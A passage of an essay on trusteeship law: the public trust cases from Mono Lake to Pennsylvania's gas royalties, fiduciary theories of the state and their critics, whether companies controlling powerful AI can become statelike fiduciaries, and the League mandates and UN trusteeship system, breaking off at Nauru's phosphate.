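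In 1994 the water board finally set a target for Mono Lake of 6,392 feet above sea level, which it expected the lake to reach in about twenty years. The lake had stood at 6,417 feet when the diversions began in 1941, and had fallen to 6,372 by 1982. In the spring of 2025 it was at about 6,383 feet, so it had regained roughly eight of the seventeen feet it needed in 1994. The case saved the lake from drying up further, but more than forty years after the court's ruling, the water was still about nine feet below the target.

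### Suing for generations unborn

In the Philippines, a group of children named future people as claimants, which neither of these cases had needed to do. In their complaint, reproduced in *Oposa vs. Factoran*, they asked a court to cancel every timber licence in the country. They said they represented "their generation as well as generations yet unborn", and accused the environment secretary of misusing forests that he held in trust for them. According to a summary by the Asian Development Bank (ADB), they argued that the country would have no forests left within ten years if logging continued at the same rate. The government replied that the matter was a political question, and a trial judge agreed and dismissed the suit.

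The Philippine Supreme Court revived the children's lawsuit in 1993. In the passage that *Oposa v Factoran* quotes, the court had "no difficulty" in ruling that they could sue "for themselves, for others of their generation and for the succeeding generations". It based this ruling on intergenerational responsibility. It also held that the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology was enforceable, and that a timber licence was a permit the state could withdraw, not a contract.

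Lawyers around the world cite *Oposa*, but its practical effect was modest. The court sent the case back for trial and told the children they could add the licence holders as defendants. The children's lawyers apparently never took it to judgment, so no court cancelled a licence because of it. The Filipino legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan called it a pyrrhic victory. He also pointed out that the children could have sued for themselves, since they would be alive when the forests ran out. On that view, what the court said about unborn generations was unnecessary to the result.

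I think Gatmaytan is right about the law. If a living child can always bring the case, the unborn rarely need standing of their own, but they would need it for harms that begin after everyone now alive has died, such as a leak from a waste store built to last two centuries.

Suing on behalf of people not yet born also risks binding them to a loss. In an ordinary class suit, a judgment binds absent class members whether their side wins or loses. If the children had gone to trial and lost, a timber company could have argued that the judgment also bound people born in 2090, even though they had no say in the choice of lawyer or the decision to sue.

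### Pennsylvania writes a deed

Pennsylvania's public trust has a settlor and written terms, which earlier critics said a trust over the Earth lacked. By 1920 loggers had stripped much of a state that was once about 90% forest, and coal companies later left some 250,000 acres of abandoned surface mines. In May 1971 voters approved an amendment to the state constitution by 1,021,342 votes to 259,979. Section 27 of its declaration of rights now makes public natural resources "the common property of all the people, including generations yet to come". As trustee, the state "shall conserve and maintain them for the benefit of all the people".

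For decades the amendment had little effect. In *Payne v Kassab* (1973), a Pennsylvania court allowed the state to widen a road through a park, mostly on the basis that officials had obeyed other statutes and made a reasonable effort to limit the damage. Judges kept using that test for more than forty years. In 2013, a plurality of the state's Supreme Court returned to the amendment's own words in a case about gas drilling, but those words became binding trust law only in a later dispute over money.

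Pennsylvania had leased land for oil and gas since 1947, and a 1955 statute reserved the proceeds for conservation, recreation, dams and flood control. Then drillers learned to extract gas from the Marcellus Shale, a rock formation under much of the state, and the payments became very large. Legislators facing a budget gap moved hundreds of millions of dollars into the General Fund, which pays for ordinary government. The Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation, an advocacy group, sued.

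In *Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation v. Commonwealth* (2017), Justice Christine Donohue held for the majority that the oil and gas under state parks and forests are trust property. She wrote that Section 27 imposes "fiduciary duties consistent with Pennsylvania trust law". A trustee who sells trust property has to keep the proceeds in the trust. Royalties are proceeds of such a sale because they are a share of the value of the gas a driller extracts, so the legislature could not spend them as it liked.

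A driller also pays a bonus for signing a lease, and rent while the lease lasts, whether or not any gas comes up. The court sent the case back to a lower court, the Commonwealth Court, to decide whether these payments are part of the capital, like royalties, or income, like interest on a family fund.

In 2019, the Commonwealth Court treated Pennsylvania's public trust like one a grandmother leaves to her family, with living people in the position of a son who receives the income for life and later generations in the position of grandchildren who receive the capital. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL), a 1947 trust statute therefore required two-thirds of the money to go to conservation and let the state spend the rest freely. From a $90 million bonus, $60 million would go to the trust and the legislature could spend $30 million on anything, including roads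 or prisons.

In July 2021 the Supreme Court reversed this and in effect returned all 90 million to the trust. Chief Justice Baer's dissent (2021) in *Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation v. Commonwealth* quotes the majority's reasoning at length. The majority held that the living and the unborn are "simultaneous beneficiaries with equal interests in the trust's management", not successive beneficiaries. It reasoned that the voters of 1971 gave nobody a right to income, so there was no income to divide. It also held that the state must resist putting "the needs of the living over those yet to be born".

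This only partly settles the conflict. In the terms of the grandmother's fund, the court abolished the son's separate share, so that both generations benefit from the same thing, a well-kept forest. But the court did not forbid the state to lease its forests, and the faster the state sells gas, the less there will be for anyone later. The state can also favour either generation when it spends conservation money, for example on car parks for today's hikers or on land that will not be good forest until 2100. For those decisions the trustee still has only the duty of impartiality, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

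Baer objected to applying the detailed rules of family trusts to two sparse sentences in a constitution. He thought general duties of prudence, loyalty and impartiality suited them better. He doubted that the voters had thought about successive or simultaneous beneficiaries. He also saw no self-dealing, since the General Fund pays for schools, roads and health services that benefit everyone. Justice Saylor (2021), in *Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation v. Commonwealth*, called it "incongruous" to apply private trust law to a public trust.

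Baer is surely right that a legislature funding schools is unlike the trustee in *Keech*, who took a lease for himself, and some of that schooling will benefit people not yet born. But legislators gain something when they use gas revenue to avoid raising taxes, because taxpayers vote and unborn people do not. A rule that keeps all the money in the trust is crude, but as with the rule in *Keech*, a judge can apply it without working out anyone's motives.

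Legislators could obey the rule without giving up much. *PA Supreme Court*, on the environmental lawyer John Dernbach's website, recounts that they assigned a large part of the lease money to the daily running costs of the state's conservation agency. The foundation sued again. If the agency costs 100 million a year in taxes and legislators replace 60 million of that with gas money, they can spend the freed 60 million on roads. All of the trust's money then goes to conservation without increasing the total spent on it.

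In 2022 the state's Supreme Court declined to strike this arrangement down on its face, because the agency's job is to look after parks and forests. But it held that the state had to account for the money. Without accounts, nobody could tell whether the trust was paying for extra conservation or just for extra roads, and a later claimant would have no evidence.

A trustee can also use its duties as an excuse to take more power. Two Pennsylvania hunting clubs challenged laws that let game wardens search private land without a warrant. Wardens had entered the clubs' land at least 15 times, and one had left a camera there for 78 days. According to For The Generations' *Punxsutawney Hunting Club v. PA Game Commission*, the Game Commission argued that the laws helped it carry out its duty under section 27 to protect wildlife. WPSU's *State Supreme Court rules warrantless searches by Pa. game officials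 are unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the justices ruled unanimously for the clubs in July, under the constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. A powerful body made trustee for humanity would probably make the commission's argument eventually.

### The climate cases

American campaigners hoped to use the public trust to protect the atmosphere, as Sax's readers had used it to protect Mono Lake. In *Alec L.*, young people asked the federal courts to declare the atmosphere a public trust and order the government to cut emissions. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2014 because the Supreme Court had recently described the public trust as a matter of state law. If that description is correct, the doctrine does not make the federal government a trustee.

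*Juliana v. United States* began in Oregon the following year. Twenty-one young plaintiffs sued, along with the climate scientist James Hansen as guardian for future generations. A trial judge let the case go forward both on the public trust and on a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. In 2020 an appeals court stopped it by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the plaintiffs had shown real injuries and that federal policy had helped cause them. But it rejected the remedy they wanted, a court-ordered national plan to phase out fossil fuels, because it thought judges would have to spend decades supervising choices that belonged to Congress and the president. The plaintiffs narrowed their claim, the appeals court ordered the case dismissed again in 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear it in March 2025.

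In October 2025, a federal judge in Montana dismissed *Lighthiser v. Trump*, a challenge by 22 young people to presidential orders promoting fossil fuels. He found much of their evidence of harm convincing, but considered himself bound by what the appeals court had said about remedies in *Juliana*, an earlier youth climate case that was also dismissed.

Young plaintiffs have done better in state courts. In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people challenged a statute that barred state agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. They won at trial, and Montana's Supreme Court upheld their victory in December 2024. The decision rests on the right to a clean and healthful environment, which Montana's constitution gives to each person, so the court did not need to call the state a trustee. People still often list *Held* with the public trust cases, and the plaintiffs had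 pleaded the trust. Hawaii comes closer to a trust victory, because its constitution says that the state holds natural resources in trust. Thirteen young people relied on this when they sued the state's transport department. The state settled in 2024, which set no precedent, and promised to eliminate transport emissions by 2045 under a court's supervision.

An environmental right may achieve little without the right wording. New York's constitution has included a right to clean air and water and a healthful environment since 2022. Residents near a hazardous waste plant invoked that right to try to make the state act against the plant, but an appeals court dismissed their claim in February 2026. Krebs (2026), in *New York Appellate Court Dismisses Green Amendment Claim*, explains that the court found nothing in the text that authorised enforcement. The court also would not order an agency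 to take a discretionary action. New York's provision names no trustee, but naming one might not have changed the result.

### Judges, legislatures and owners

James Huffman, a law professor at Lewis & Clark in Oregon, has argued since the 1980s that the modern public trust doctrine is a mistake. In *A Fish Out of Water* (1989) and later work, he says the old doctrine was a narrow property rule that gave the public something like a right of way over tidal and navigable waters for fishing, trade and travel. In his view, Sax and his followers turned it into a general licence for judges to protect whatever they think important. He objects to courts overruling elected legislators who have decided, for example, to drain a marsh. He also thinks a state that takes back a water right a farmer has used for forty years should pay the farmer, as it would for any other property.

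Defenders reply that the farmer's title was always subject to the trust, so the state takes nothing from him when it enforces the limit. On democracy, they say that courts applying the doctrine usually send the decision back to elected officials and require them to make it publicly. The California court did this in the Mono Lake case and did not set a lake level itself.

The reply about democracy is good, and strongest in Pennsylvania, where the judges were enforcing a provision that voters had approved by nearly four to one. The reply about property is weaker, because it works only if owners could have known about the limit when they bought. Los Angeles built an aqueduct in reliance on a state permit, and in 1940 the city's lawyers could hardly have predicted the 1983 decision. When a court extends the trust to something new, the "old" limit on the owner's title is partly the court's invention.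 This would be a serious problem for any court that ruled that a company's AI system had always been subject to a public trust.

The successful cases have more in common in the kind of dispute they involved than in their doctrine. Each concerned an identifiable asset, such as a lakebed, a lake or a fund, and challenged a specific decision that a judge could undo or send back without taking over a whole field of policy. *Held* was similar in that the court only had to strike down a statute. *Juliana* did not involve such a decision. Its plaintiffs probably had better evidence of harm than the National Audubon Society ever did, but they lost because no judge could say what a ruling in their favor would require in practice.

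The complaints also all came from living people, who had their own reasons. Birdwatchers wanted the gulls back, and children wanted to grow up in a country with forests. Future generations benefited because their interests happened to match those of a party able to sue, which in *Illinois Central* was the state. None of these courts had to rule for future generations against the united wishes of living people. The Pennsylvania court came closest when it denied living people a third of some gas revenue.

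### What a government may not hand over to an AI holder

Pennsylvania's trust covers public natural resources, and an AI model that a company trained on its own computers is not one. In all of these cases, the trustee was a government. The doctrine therefore does not make an AI company a trustee, but it can limit the company's use of resources held in trust, as it limited Los Angeles. If a data centre in California takes its cooling water from a stream that feeds a lake like Mono, its water right is subject to the state's continuing supervision.

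A bolder argument starts from Field's comparison between the trust and the police power. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court had already held that a legislature cannot bargain away the police power, because later legislatures must be able to protect the public. Mississippi had granted a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery and then banned lotteries, and the Court upheld the ban over the company's objection that it broke the contract. Together with *Illinois Central*, this suggests that a government cannot irrevocably transfer its core powers, or irreplaceable public resources, to an AI holder. Neither case decided that question, and a court could reasonably reject the inference.

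The inference from *Illinois Central* would still let governments buy AI. Suppose a state hires a company to run a system that decides welfare claims. If the contract lasts three years and the state keeps its records and some experienced staff, the state has only bought a service. Suppose instead that the contract lasts forty years and forbids the state to use anyone else's system. The company holds the only complete records, the state may not inspect how the system decides, and the state has dismissed every official who knew how to do the work. A governor elected in year ten on a promise to change the rules may be unable to do so. On that inference, the terms that prevent her from taking the power back would be the breach.

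Such a duty does fairly well on the test of breach, because an outsider could read the contract and check whether the state can end it and still decide welfare claims the next day. It does less well on the other tests. A state attorney general could sue, as in Illinois, but may work for the governor who signed the contract, and whether a taxpayer could sue instead varies from state to state. The remedy is also weaker. Illinois got its harbour back because the lake was still there, but a court that can quickly cancel a contract can't restore a department whose staff left fifteen years ago. The argument is therefore much more useful before anyone signs, as a reason to insist on a right to terminate, copies of the records, and enough trained people to take over.

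Governments also often bind their successors, and judges mostly let them. In 2008 Chicago leased its parking meters to private investors for 75 years in return for about $1.15 billion. Residents argued that the city had bargained away its police power over its streets, but an Illinois appeals court rejected the challenge in 2014. The city could still close a street or remove a meter if it compensated the investors. An AI company with careful lawyers would copy this arrangement. The state would formally keep every power, but using one would require a payment that no governor would want to make. Courts that accepted the parking meter lease might well accept this too. I think they should not, because a city that overpays to close a street can still close it, while a state that has lost its records and staff has no alternative to the company.

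*Alec L.* is a further obstacle. If the public trust is only state law, it does not restrain the national government, which has the most dangerous powers to give away because it controls the army and the intelligence services. Someone challenging the national government would need a different rule. The closest may be the one the Supreme Court used in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) to strike down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. The Court objected to giving private parties power over people whose interests might conflict with theirs.

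All these arguments depend on the government having granted something. A company might instead build its system with investors' money, sell it to willing customers, and gain more power over people's lives than most governments have. A court would then have no government grant to revoke.

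## Does power over other people make its holder their fiduciary?

If power over others is enough to create a fiduciary duty, a company could owe one to the people under its power even if it had received nothing from any government. Legal theorists have made this kind of argument about states. In *Sovereignty's Promise* (2012), Evan Fox-Decent, a law professor at McGill University, argues that a state is the fiduciary of its people, and that this relationship gives it the authority to make and enforce law. He and Evan Criddle, a law professor at William & Mary, have also applied the argument to international law. Whether it extends to those who control powerful AI depends on where the duty comes from.

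### Locke's trust

In *Fiduciary Government*, Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues trace the idea back to Cicero, who compared governing to a trustee's office. Its best-known forerunner is John Locke, who in 1690 described the power to make laws as "a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". Locke thought that people set up governments to protect their lives, liberty and property, and that they may take the power back from a government that betrays those ends. American judges adopted the language. In *Stone v. Mississippi*, a lottery case, the Supreme Court called governing "a trust committed by the people to the government".

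Locke's trust has a settlor, since the people hand over the power. But hardly anyone has ever done so. Most people are born under a government they never chose, and Locke had to argue that even someone travelling on a country's roads has silently agreed to obey its laws. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man agrees to a captain's rule by staying on the ship, even though he had been carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

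### From power to duty

Fox-Decent keeps Locke's trust but drops the consent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Anyone who holds discretionary power over people who cannot exercise that power themselves is their fiduciary.
- The state holds such power over everyone subject to it.
- The state may therefore hold its power only on their behalf.

Fox-Decent calls the state a "public agent of necessity". In private law, an agent of necessity acts for someone who has not asked for help. If a cargo of fruit starts to rot and the ship's captain cannot reach its owner, the captain may sell it without permission, but must do so for the owner's benefit.

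The idea that a state is necessary comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that each person has a right to be their own master, so nobody may use another as a mere instrument. If two neighbours disagree about where a boundary runs, neither has the right to impose an answer on the other, so they need an independent court. The state therefore has powers that no private person could rightly have, and uses them on people who never agreed to them.

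This is awkward for a follower of Kant, because being in someone else's power looks a lot like being their instrument. Fox-Decent and Criddle respond with Kant's account of parents. Kant concluded that because parents bring a child into the world without asking it, the child has a right to their care until it can look after itself, and they may not treat it as something they made and own. They may send a six-year-old to school as part of her upbringing, but not down a mine to pay off their debts. Their authority comes with the duty to care for the child, and neither depends on the child's consent.

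In *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (2009), Fox-Decent and Criddle apply the same reasoning to government. They argue that a state takes on a fiduciary duty when it assumes "irresistible sovereign powers", and that people's human rights follow from that duty. These rights protect people from instrumentalization (being used as a mere means) and from domination. A landlord who can evict his tenant on a whim dominates her even if he never does it, because she depends on his kindness. A law that requires him to have a good reason would help.

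Paul Gowder, a legal scholar who reviewed Criddle and Fox-Decent's book *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, thinks the fiduciary theory improves on older theories of legitimacy. In *Institutions and Instrumentalization in International Law* (2018), Gowder explains that some theories judge a government by how it got its power, and fail because they rely on consent that nobody gave. Others judge a government by what it does with its power, and may justify a dictator who makes everyone better off. The fiduciary theory also looks mostly at what a government does, but it prohibits domination, which rules out even a benevolent dictator. For the same reason, the power of an AI holder who promised to cure cancer in return for freedom to act without constraint would be illegitimate.

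### Is power enough?

Private law gives only limited support to the idea that power over people makes its holder their fiduciary. Leib and Galoob's *Fiduciary Political Theory* quotes a well-known list from the 1987 Canadian case *Frame v. Smith*. In relationships where courts have imposed fiduciary duties, the fiduciary seems to have some discretion or power, can use it alone to affect the beneficiary's legal or practical interests, and has the beneficiary at his mercy. But this list describes relationships that courts had already treated as fiduciary, so it does not show that everyone with such power is a fiduciary. For example, a driver whose car breaks down in winter in a town with one mechanic is at his mercy. He may not cheat her, but he may make a profit on the repair, which a trustee could not do without permission.

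Canada's Supreme Court later required an express or implied undertaking to act loyally, in addition to power, in *Galambos v. Perez* (2009). An AI company's public promises may amount to such an undertaking, but its duty would then come from those promises rather than from its power.

Kant's example of parents has a similar limit. A stranger alone with a lost child has great power over her for an hour, but he owes her much less than her parents do, because they are the reason she exists and needs care. The example therefore supports the narrower principle that whoever makes other people dependent, or takes charge of their affairs, must act for them. A state clearly does both. It forbids people to punish thieves themselves, so they depend on its police and courts. Fox-Decent and Criddle trace the duty to the state's *assumption* of power, and a body that takes on the job of governing has done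 something close to giving an undertaking.

In his *Preface* to a set of essays on *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, Mégret (2018) objects that fiduciary theory provides a standard for how rulers use their power but largely leaves out whether they should have it. The governed might ask, "Who asked you to have fiduciary duties towards me?" Catalans who want independence will not give up because Madrid governs them conscientiously. Mégret points out that colonial governments also claimed to act for the good of the peoples they ruled.

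Mégret is right that good conduct does not give anyone a right to rule, but someone without that right can still have duties. Under international law, an occupying army has duties to the local population whether or not it had any right to invade, and performing them does not give it a right to stay. Similarly, a kidnapper must both feed his captive and release her. Fox-Decent's argument allows for this because it starts from power that people cannot exercise themselves. For example, once a child grows up, her guardian's remaining duty is to hand over what belongs to her.

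### Whose interests?

Seth Davis, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that a whole public can be a beneficiary in any useful sense. In *The Private Law State* (2018), Davis asks whose fiduciary a member of Congress is supposed to be. The beneficiaries could be the voters who elected her, everyone in her district or the whole American people. Criddle and colleagues acknowledge that foreigners and future citizens could also be beneficiaries. The trustee of a family fund knows who the beneficiaries are, at least by description, and roughly what they want from the money. In a passage that Leib and Galoob quote, Davis wrote that this has "no real analogue in public law". A city council choosing which of two neighbourhoods a new flight path will cross cannot do what is best for both.

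Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that many ordinary fiduciaries serve more than one interest. A lawyer must fight for her client but may not lie to the court, so she has what they call a dual commission, one from the client and one from the public. They argue that a fiduciary with a dual commission owes fair and reasonable regard, not undivided loyalty. Miller and Gold point out that some fiduciaries serve an abstract purpose rather than particular people. The trustee of the grandmother's fund also had beneficiaries whose interests conflicted.

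These replies show that a fiduciary can have beneficiaries whose interests conflict. But fair regard, like a trustee's duty of impartiality, leaves the fiduciary a wide choice. The council could show fair regard to both neighbourhoods and still choose either flight path. Criddle and Fox-Decent's general test of legitimacy has the same weakness. It requires that a state's actions be interpretable as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power, and a competent government lawyer can interpret almost any action that way.

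Davis thinks this difficulty is built into the project. The more closely courts copy the detailed rules of private law, the worse those rules fit the state, but relying more on the general idea of a fiduciary gives courts less guidance. He gives the example of politicians who draw their own electoral districts, much as a company director might approve a contract with himself. A director can resolve the conflict of interest by leaving the decision to colleagues who have nothing to gain. Politicians could similarly appoint a commission, but commissioners with no stake in who wins are very hard to find.

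Private law is most useful against officials who use their position for personal gain. In *The false promise of fiduciary government*, Davis notes that American lawmakers have mostly kept to narrow rules against corruption and self-dealing, which he thinks lend little support to a general theory of fiduciary government. In his chapter of *Fiduciary Government*, Theodore Rave explains that a ban on self-dealing does little to stop a majority from exploiting a minority, which is a different problem from an agent cheating the person he works for. An AI company could refuse every improper profit and still train its system to suit most of its users at the expense of the rest.

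Gowder doubts that Kant's ban on using people merely as means can tell a fiduciary which trade-offs to avoid. A small military operation to stop a genocide may be justified even though it will kill some civilians, while the firebombing of Dresden was not. Both sacrifice some people for others, and the obvious differences are the numbers involved and the need, which are not supposed to affect whether someone is treated as a mere means. Fox-Decent replied by email that a state can plausibly act on behalf even of the people whom a humanitarian intervention harms. Gowder accepts that this separates the two cases, but he thinks ordinary judgements of proportionality allow more. They might let a state shoot one innocent person to save a hundred others, even though the state would hardly be acting on that person's behalf.

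He would rather put more weight on institutions. A state that tortures prisoners has to employ torturers, and people who can do that work are unlikely to treat others decently. So the state has a secondary duty not to build an institution that tortures. Fiduciary law already contains duties of this sort. Lawyers have to keep their clients' money in a separate account, which makes the money harder to spend by mistake, and an auditor can check whether the account exists.

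### Does it matter why the fiduciary did it?

Law professors Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob object for a different reason. They think fiduciary law governs how people deliberate as well as how they behave. A driver who obeys the speed limit because he fears a fine has fully complied with the law. But on their view, a fiduciary who looks after her beneficiary only because they share a religion falls short, because she acts for the wrong reason. They think she must also keep looking for new information about what the beneficiary needs.

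Leib and Galoob conclude that this model suits judges well and might suit government agencies, but does not suit states under international law, which generally assesses states by what they do. In one of their examples, a country refuses to extradite people because it wants to please an ally. It doesn't know that the country requesting them tortures prisoners. The refusal protects these people from torture, so Leib and Galoob think it complies with human rights law, even though the motive had nothing to do with the people's rights.

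In *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (2016), Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that Leib and Galoob have confused law with friendship. A friend who visits you in hospital only to impress someone else isn't much of a friend, but courts do not hold trustees to that standard. Good faith is no defence for a trustee who takes a forbidden profit, as in *Keech*, and a trustee who does his job properly only because he is afraid of being sued has still fulfilled his duty. Criddle and Fox-Decent again rely on Kant, who held that the law can force people to do the right thing but not to do it for the right reason.

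They agree that a fiduciary has to deliberate, but they think the law examines the reasons he can give in public, not his private motives. They also argue that international law gives deliberation more weight than Leib and Galoob allow. In *Agiza v. Sweden* (2005), the UN Committee Against Torture affirmed that a state breaks the ban on deporting people to face torture if it disregards a serious risk when it deports someone, even if he is never tortured.

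The reply succeeds on motives. That helps anyone who wants to apply the theory to companies, since an outsider can check what a board did and what reasons it gave, but not what its members privately wanted. Leib and Galoob also imagined a hedge fund whose managers leave every investment decision to a computer program. They thought the managers would be disloyal even if they took no forbidden profit. Criddle and Fox-Decent know of no case in which a court has held this. By their own account, however, the duty of care requires a fiduciary to weigh the options and develop a reasonable rationale, so managers who cannot explain the program's decisions might not meet it.

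The reply is weaker on international law. Human rights courts do require states to justify themselves, but plenty of people have to give reasons without being fiduciaries. An employer may have to explain a dismissal without having to put the employee's interests before his own. So the practice is consistent with the fiduciary theory but doesn't require it. This matters because Criddle and Fox-Decent say they infer the theory as the best explanation of laws that states already accept, rather than deducing it from Kant, and there is no comparable body of law about companies that control powerful AI. Mégret makes a related point, that the theory is most convincing where it is least useful, in explaining duties that lawyers already recognise, and persuades fewer people when it proposes new ones.

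The theory's flexibility has also attracted suspicion. *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, which criticizes similar arguments about the American constitution, says scholars have used them for so many purposes that their convenience "should make us wary".

### Outsiders and people not yet born

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer at Tel Aviv University, argues that sovereignty includes a trusteeship toward humanity at large. He writes that a state used to resemble a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts, but today it is more like a small flat in a crowded tower block. He thinks governments should therefore take account of how their policies affect outsiders, even where no treaty requires it. On this view, if a company's AI system destroys the livelihood of a farmer in a country where the company sells nothing, the company's home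 state should consider him even though he is not subject to its laws.

This modest duty requires a government that plans a dam to consider the farmers downstream in the next country, but not to put them first. In Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti stresses that he wants to give foreigners a voice in decisions that affect them, not to license states to interfere in one another's affairs. A research project he led also concluded that international law already imposes some duties of this kind, according to the *Final Report Summary* from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

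Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, points out that the International Court of Justice used that phrase in its 2025 climate opinion, in connection with fairness between generations. He reads the opinion as supporting his theory in several respects. But the theory relies on giving people a voice, which is difficult to do for people who do not exist yet.

Fox-Decent and Criddle's theory has a further difficulty, because the duty it describes is owed to people who are subject to a power. Today's governments can affect a woman born in 2150, but today's officials can't arrest her or tax her. If affecting people were enough to create the duty, the word "fiduciary" would no longer mean much, since it would cover a factory owner's relationship to everyone downwind, and the law already deals with pollution in other ways.

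One answer is that states outlive their officials. A bank can act as trustee for grandchildren born after all its current staff retire, and the state that governs the woman in 2150 may be the same legal body that exists today. That state will owe her security under the law, so officials who leave it unable to provide that security would breach this future duty. This answer keeps to the strict meaning of subjection, but it does not help her if the state collapses before she is born, and it covers only damage to the state's ability to govern.

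Another answer is that some decisions rule later people as well as affecting them. A government that burns too much coal leaves them with a worse climate, but they can still decide how to live with it. If it adopts a constitution that nobody can ever amend, or puts the army under an AI system that nobody can switch off, it has made their decisions for them. That looks like domination, since they are subject to the will of people who never had to give them a reason. Fox-Decent and Criddle do not limit the duty to such decisions, but their theory gives a good reason to do so. The living would then be fiduciaries for the unborn only over what they make irreversible, which is narrower than Weiss's planetary trust and easier to apply.

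Kant bases parents' duties on their having brought a child into the world without its consent. This reasoning might apply to the living as a whole, because each generation does the same to the next. It does not apply to an AI company, which has not created anyone.

### When is a company like a state?

Fox-Decent and Criddle describe human rights as arising between people and "states (or statelike actors)". They give examples of public fiduciaries that govern people without being their own state, including occupying armies and the international administrations that ran East Timor and Kosovo. All of these governed people who had not chosen them, which is very different from selling people something. They discuss companies in a note to *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, but only to explain why a company lacks a people's right of self-determination. The note leaves open whether a company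 can owe a state's duties.

If a company sells the best AI system in the world for translating letters, its customers may be very sorry to lose it, but they can still go back to dictionaries or buy from a competitor. A court can stop the company if it breaks the law. The company owes its customers honesty and reasonable care, as any seller does, but within those limits it may put its shareholders' profit ahead of their interests.

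Now suppose another company's system is used to decide who gets bail. The defendant cannot choose a different supplier, but the company is not statelike if judges review its recommendations and often reject them. The company then works for the state, which remains the defendant's fiduciary, just as a trustee who hires an investment manager remains responsible for supervising him. But if the judges no longer know how the system decides, have no staff to do the work without it and approve whatever it recommends, the company becomes statelike because in practice it decides who gets bail.

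The same reasoning applies to police and elections. A company that supplies vote-counting software is an ordinary contractor if officials keep the paper ballots and can count them by hand. If there are no paper ballots and only the company can say who won, it has a power no private person should have over others. Assessing any AI holder therefore means asking whether the people affected can refuse its decisions and whether a public body can in practice overrule or replace it.

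| What the company does | Can the people affected refuse? | Can a public body overrule or replace it? | Statelike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells translation software | Yes | Yes | No |
| Controls a model that most businesses depend on | Only at great cost | Yes, by regulation | No |
| Recommends bail to judges who check its work | No | Yes | No, the state is still in charge |
| Decides bail because judges cannot check or replace it | No | No | Yes |

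A company that most businesses depend on is the hardest case, because it can ruin people without giving them orders. But the law has long imposed duties on such firms that are less demanding than a fiduciary's. English judges required innkeepers to take in any traveller who could pay a reasonable price, since a traveller at nightfall had little choice, but innkeepers did not have to run their inns for travellers' benefit. A legislature can similarly require an AI company to serve everyone on fair terms. If the company became so powerful that no legislature could make it obey, it would be statelike even if it ran no courts.

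On Fox-Decent and Criddle's theory, a company would not have to misuse its power over people to dominate them. A landlord dominates his tenant before he evicts her. Likewise, a company whose system could shut down a country's electricity at will would dominate the people there even before it did so, if no government could prevent the shutdown and nobody could pursue the company afterwards. Drivers are able to run over pedestrians but do not dominate them, because the police will pursue a driver who runs someone over.

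Many real companies will be somewhere in between, and their position may change gradually. A court that starts by checking every recommendation may check one in ten after a good year, and one in a hundred after budget cuts. The company may gain power this way without anyone there seeking it, so there may be no moment when it gave anything like an undertaking. The narrower principle still applies if the company knows that people have come to depend on its decisions and keeps making them.

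Even so, calling such a company a fiduciary may not by itself change how it behaves. *Why Fiduciary Duties Fail to Bridge the Public-Private Law Gap* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) uses game theory to study private bodies that do public or nearly public jobs, such as approving healthcare claims. It concludes that a duty to put self-interest aside does not work in the long run without targeted regulation and enforcement. An insurer that saves money whenever it refuses a claim will find reasons to refuse. A bail company paid by the case would be similarly tempted to refuse reviews, because each one takes time. The company would also lose its power if it fulfilled the duty that matters most to the man in the cell, which is to give the judges the records, explanations and training they need to decide without its help.

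## How did trusteeship work for peoples who could not hold the trustee to account?

Between 1920 and 1994, several of the world's most powerful states governed other peoples under agreements that described their power as a trust. The people they governed could not vote them out and had almost no way to sue them. This is the closest history has come to a test of trusteeship over people who cannot hold the trustee to account.

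### The sacred trust

At the end of the First World War, the victors held Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. They agreed to govern these territories as mandates under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, instead of annexing them. Article 22 of the League's founding treaty described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation".

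Each governing power sent a yearly report to the Permanent Mandates Commission, a small panel of experts in Geneva, many of them former colonial officials. The commission could question the power's representative, but it did not visit the territories. It could only advise the League's Council, where Britain and France had permanent seats. Inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about. The Bondelswarts, a people in what is now Namibia, resisted a tax on their dogs. In 1922 South Africa, which held the mandate for the territory, sent troops and aircraft against them and killed about a hundred people. The commission criticised South Africa, but nobody punished it.

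The United Nations replaced the mandates with a better-supervised trusteeship system. Its Trusteeship Council accepted petitions directly, heard petitioners in person and sent missions to the territories. But states that governed trust territories held half the seats. In 1954 people from the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed in trust, asked the council to stop American nuclear tests there after fallout from one test made islanders ill. The council recommended precautions for any further tests the United States considered necessary, and the tests went on until 1958. Unlike most colonial subjects, petitioners could make the trustee explain itself in public, but they had no power to stop it.

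All eleven UN trust territories eventually became independent or joined another state, ending with Palau in 1994. It is hard to say how much trusteeship contributed to this, because most ordinary colonies became independent in the same decades.

South Africa refused to put Namibia under the new system. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the old mandate still bound South Africa, so two former League members, Ethiopia and Liberia, sued it for breaking the mandate. In 1966 the judges split evenly, and the court's president used his casting vote to rule that neither country had a legal right to complain about how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The inhabitants could not sue because only states can bring cases to the court. The League, which had been entitled to hold South Africa to account, no longer existed, so nobody could enforce in that court the duty South Africa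 still had.

### Nauru's phosphate

Nauru is a small Pacific island whose soil was rich in phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser. Britain, Australia and New Zealand agreed on how to mine the island in July 1919, but did not receive the mandate for it until December 1920, according to the International Court of Justice's *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992).

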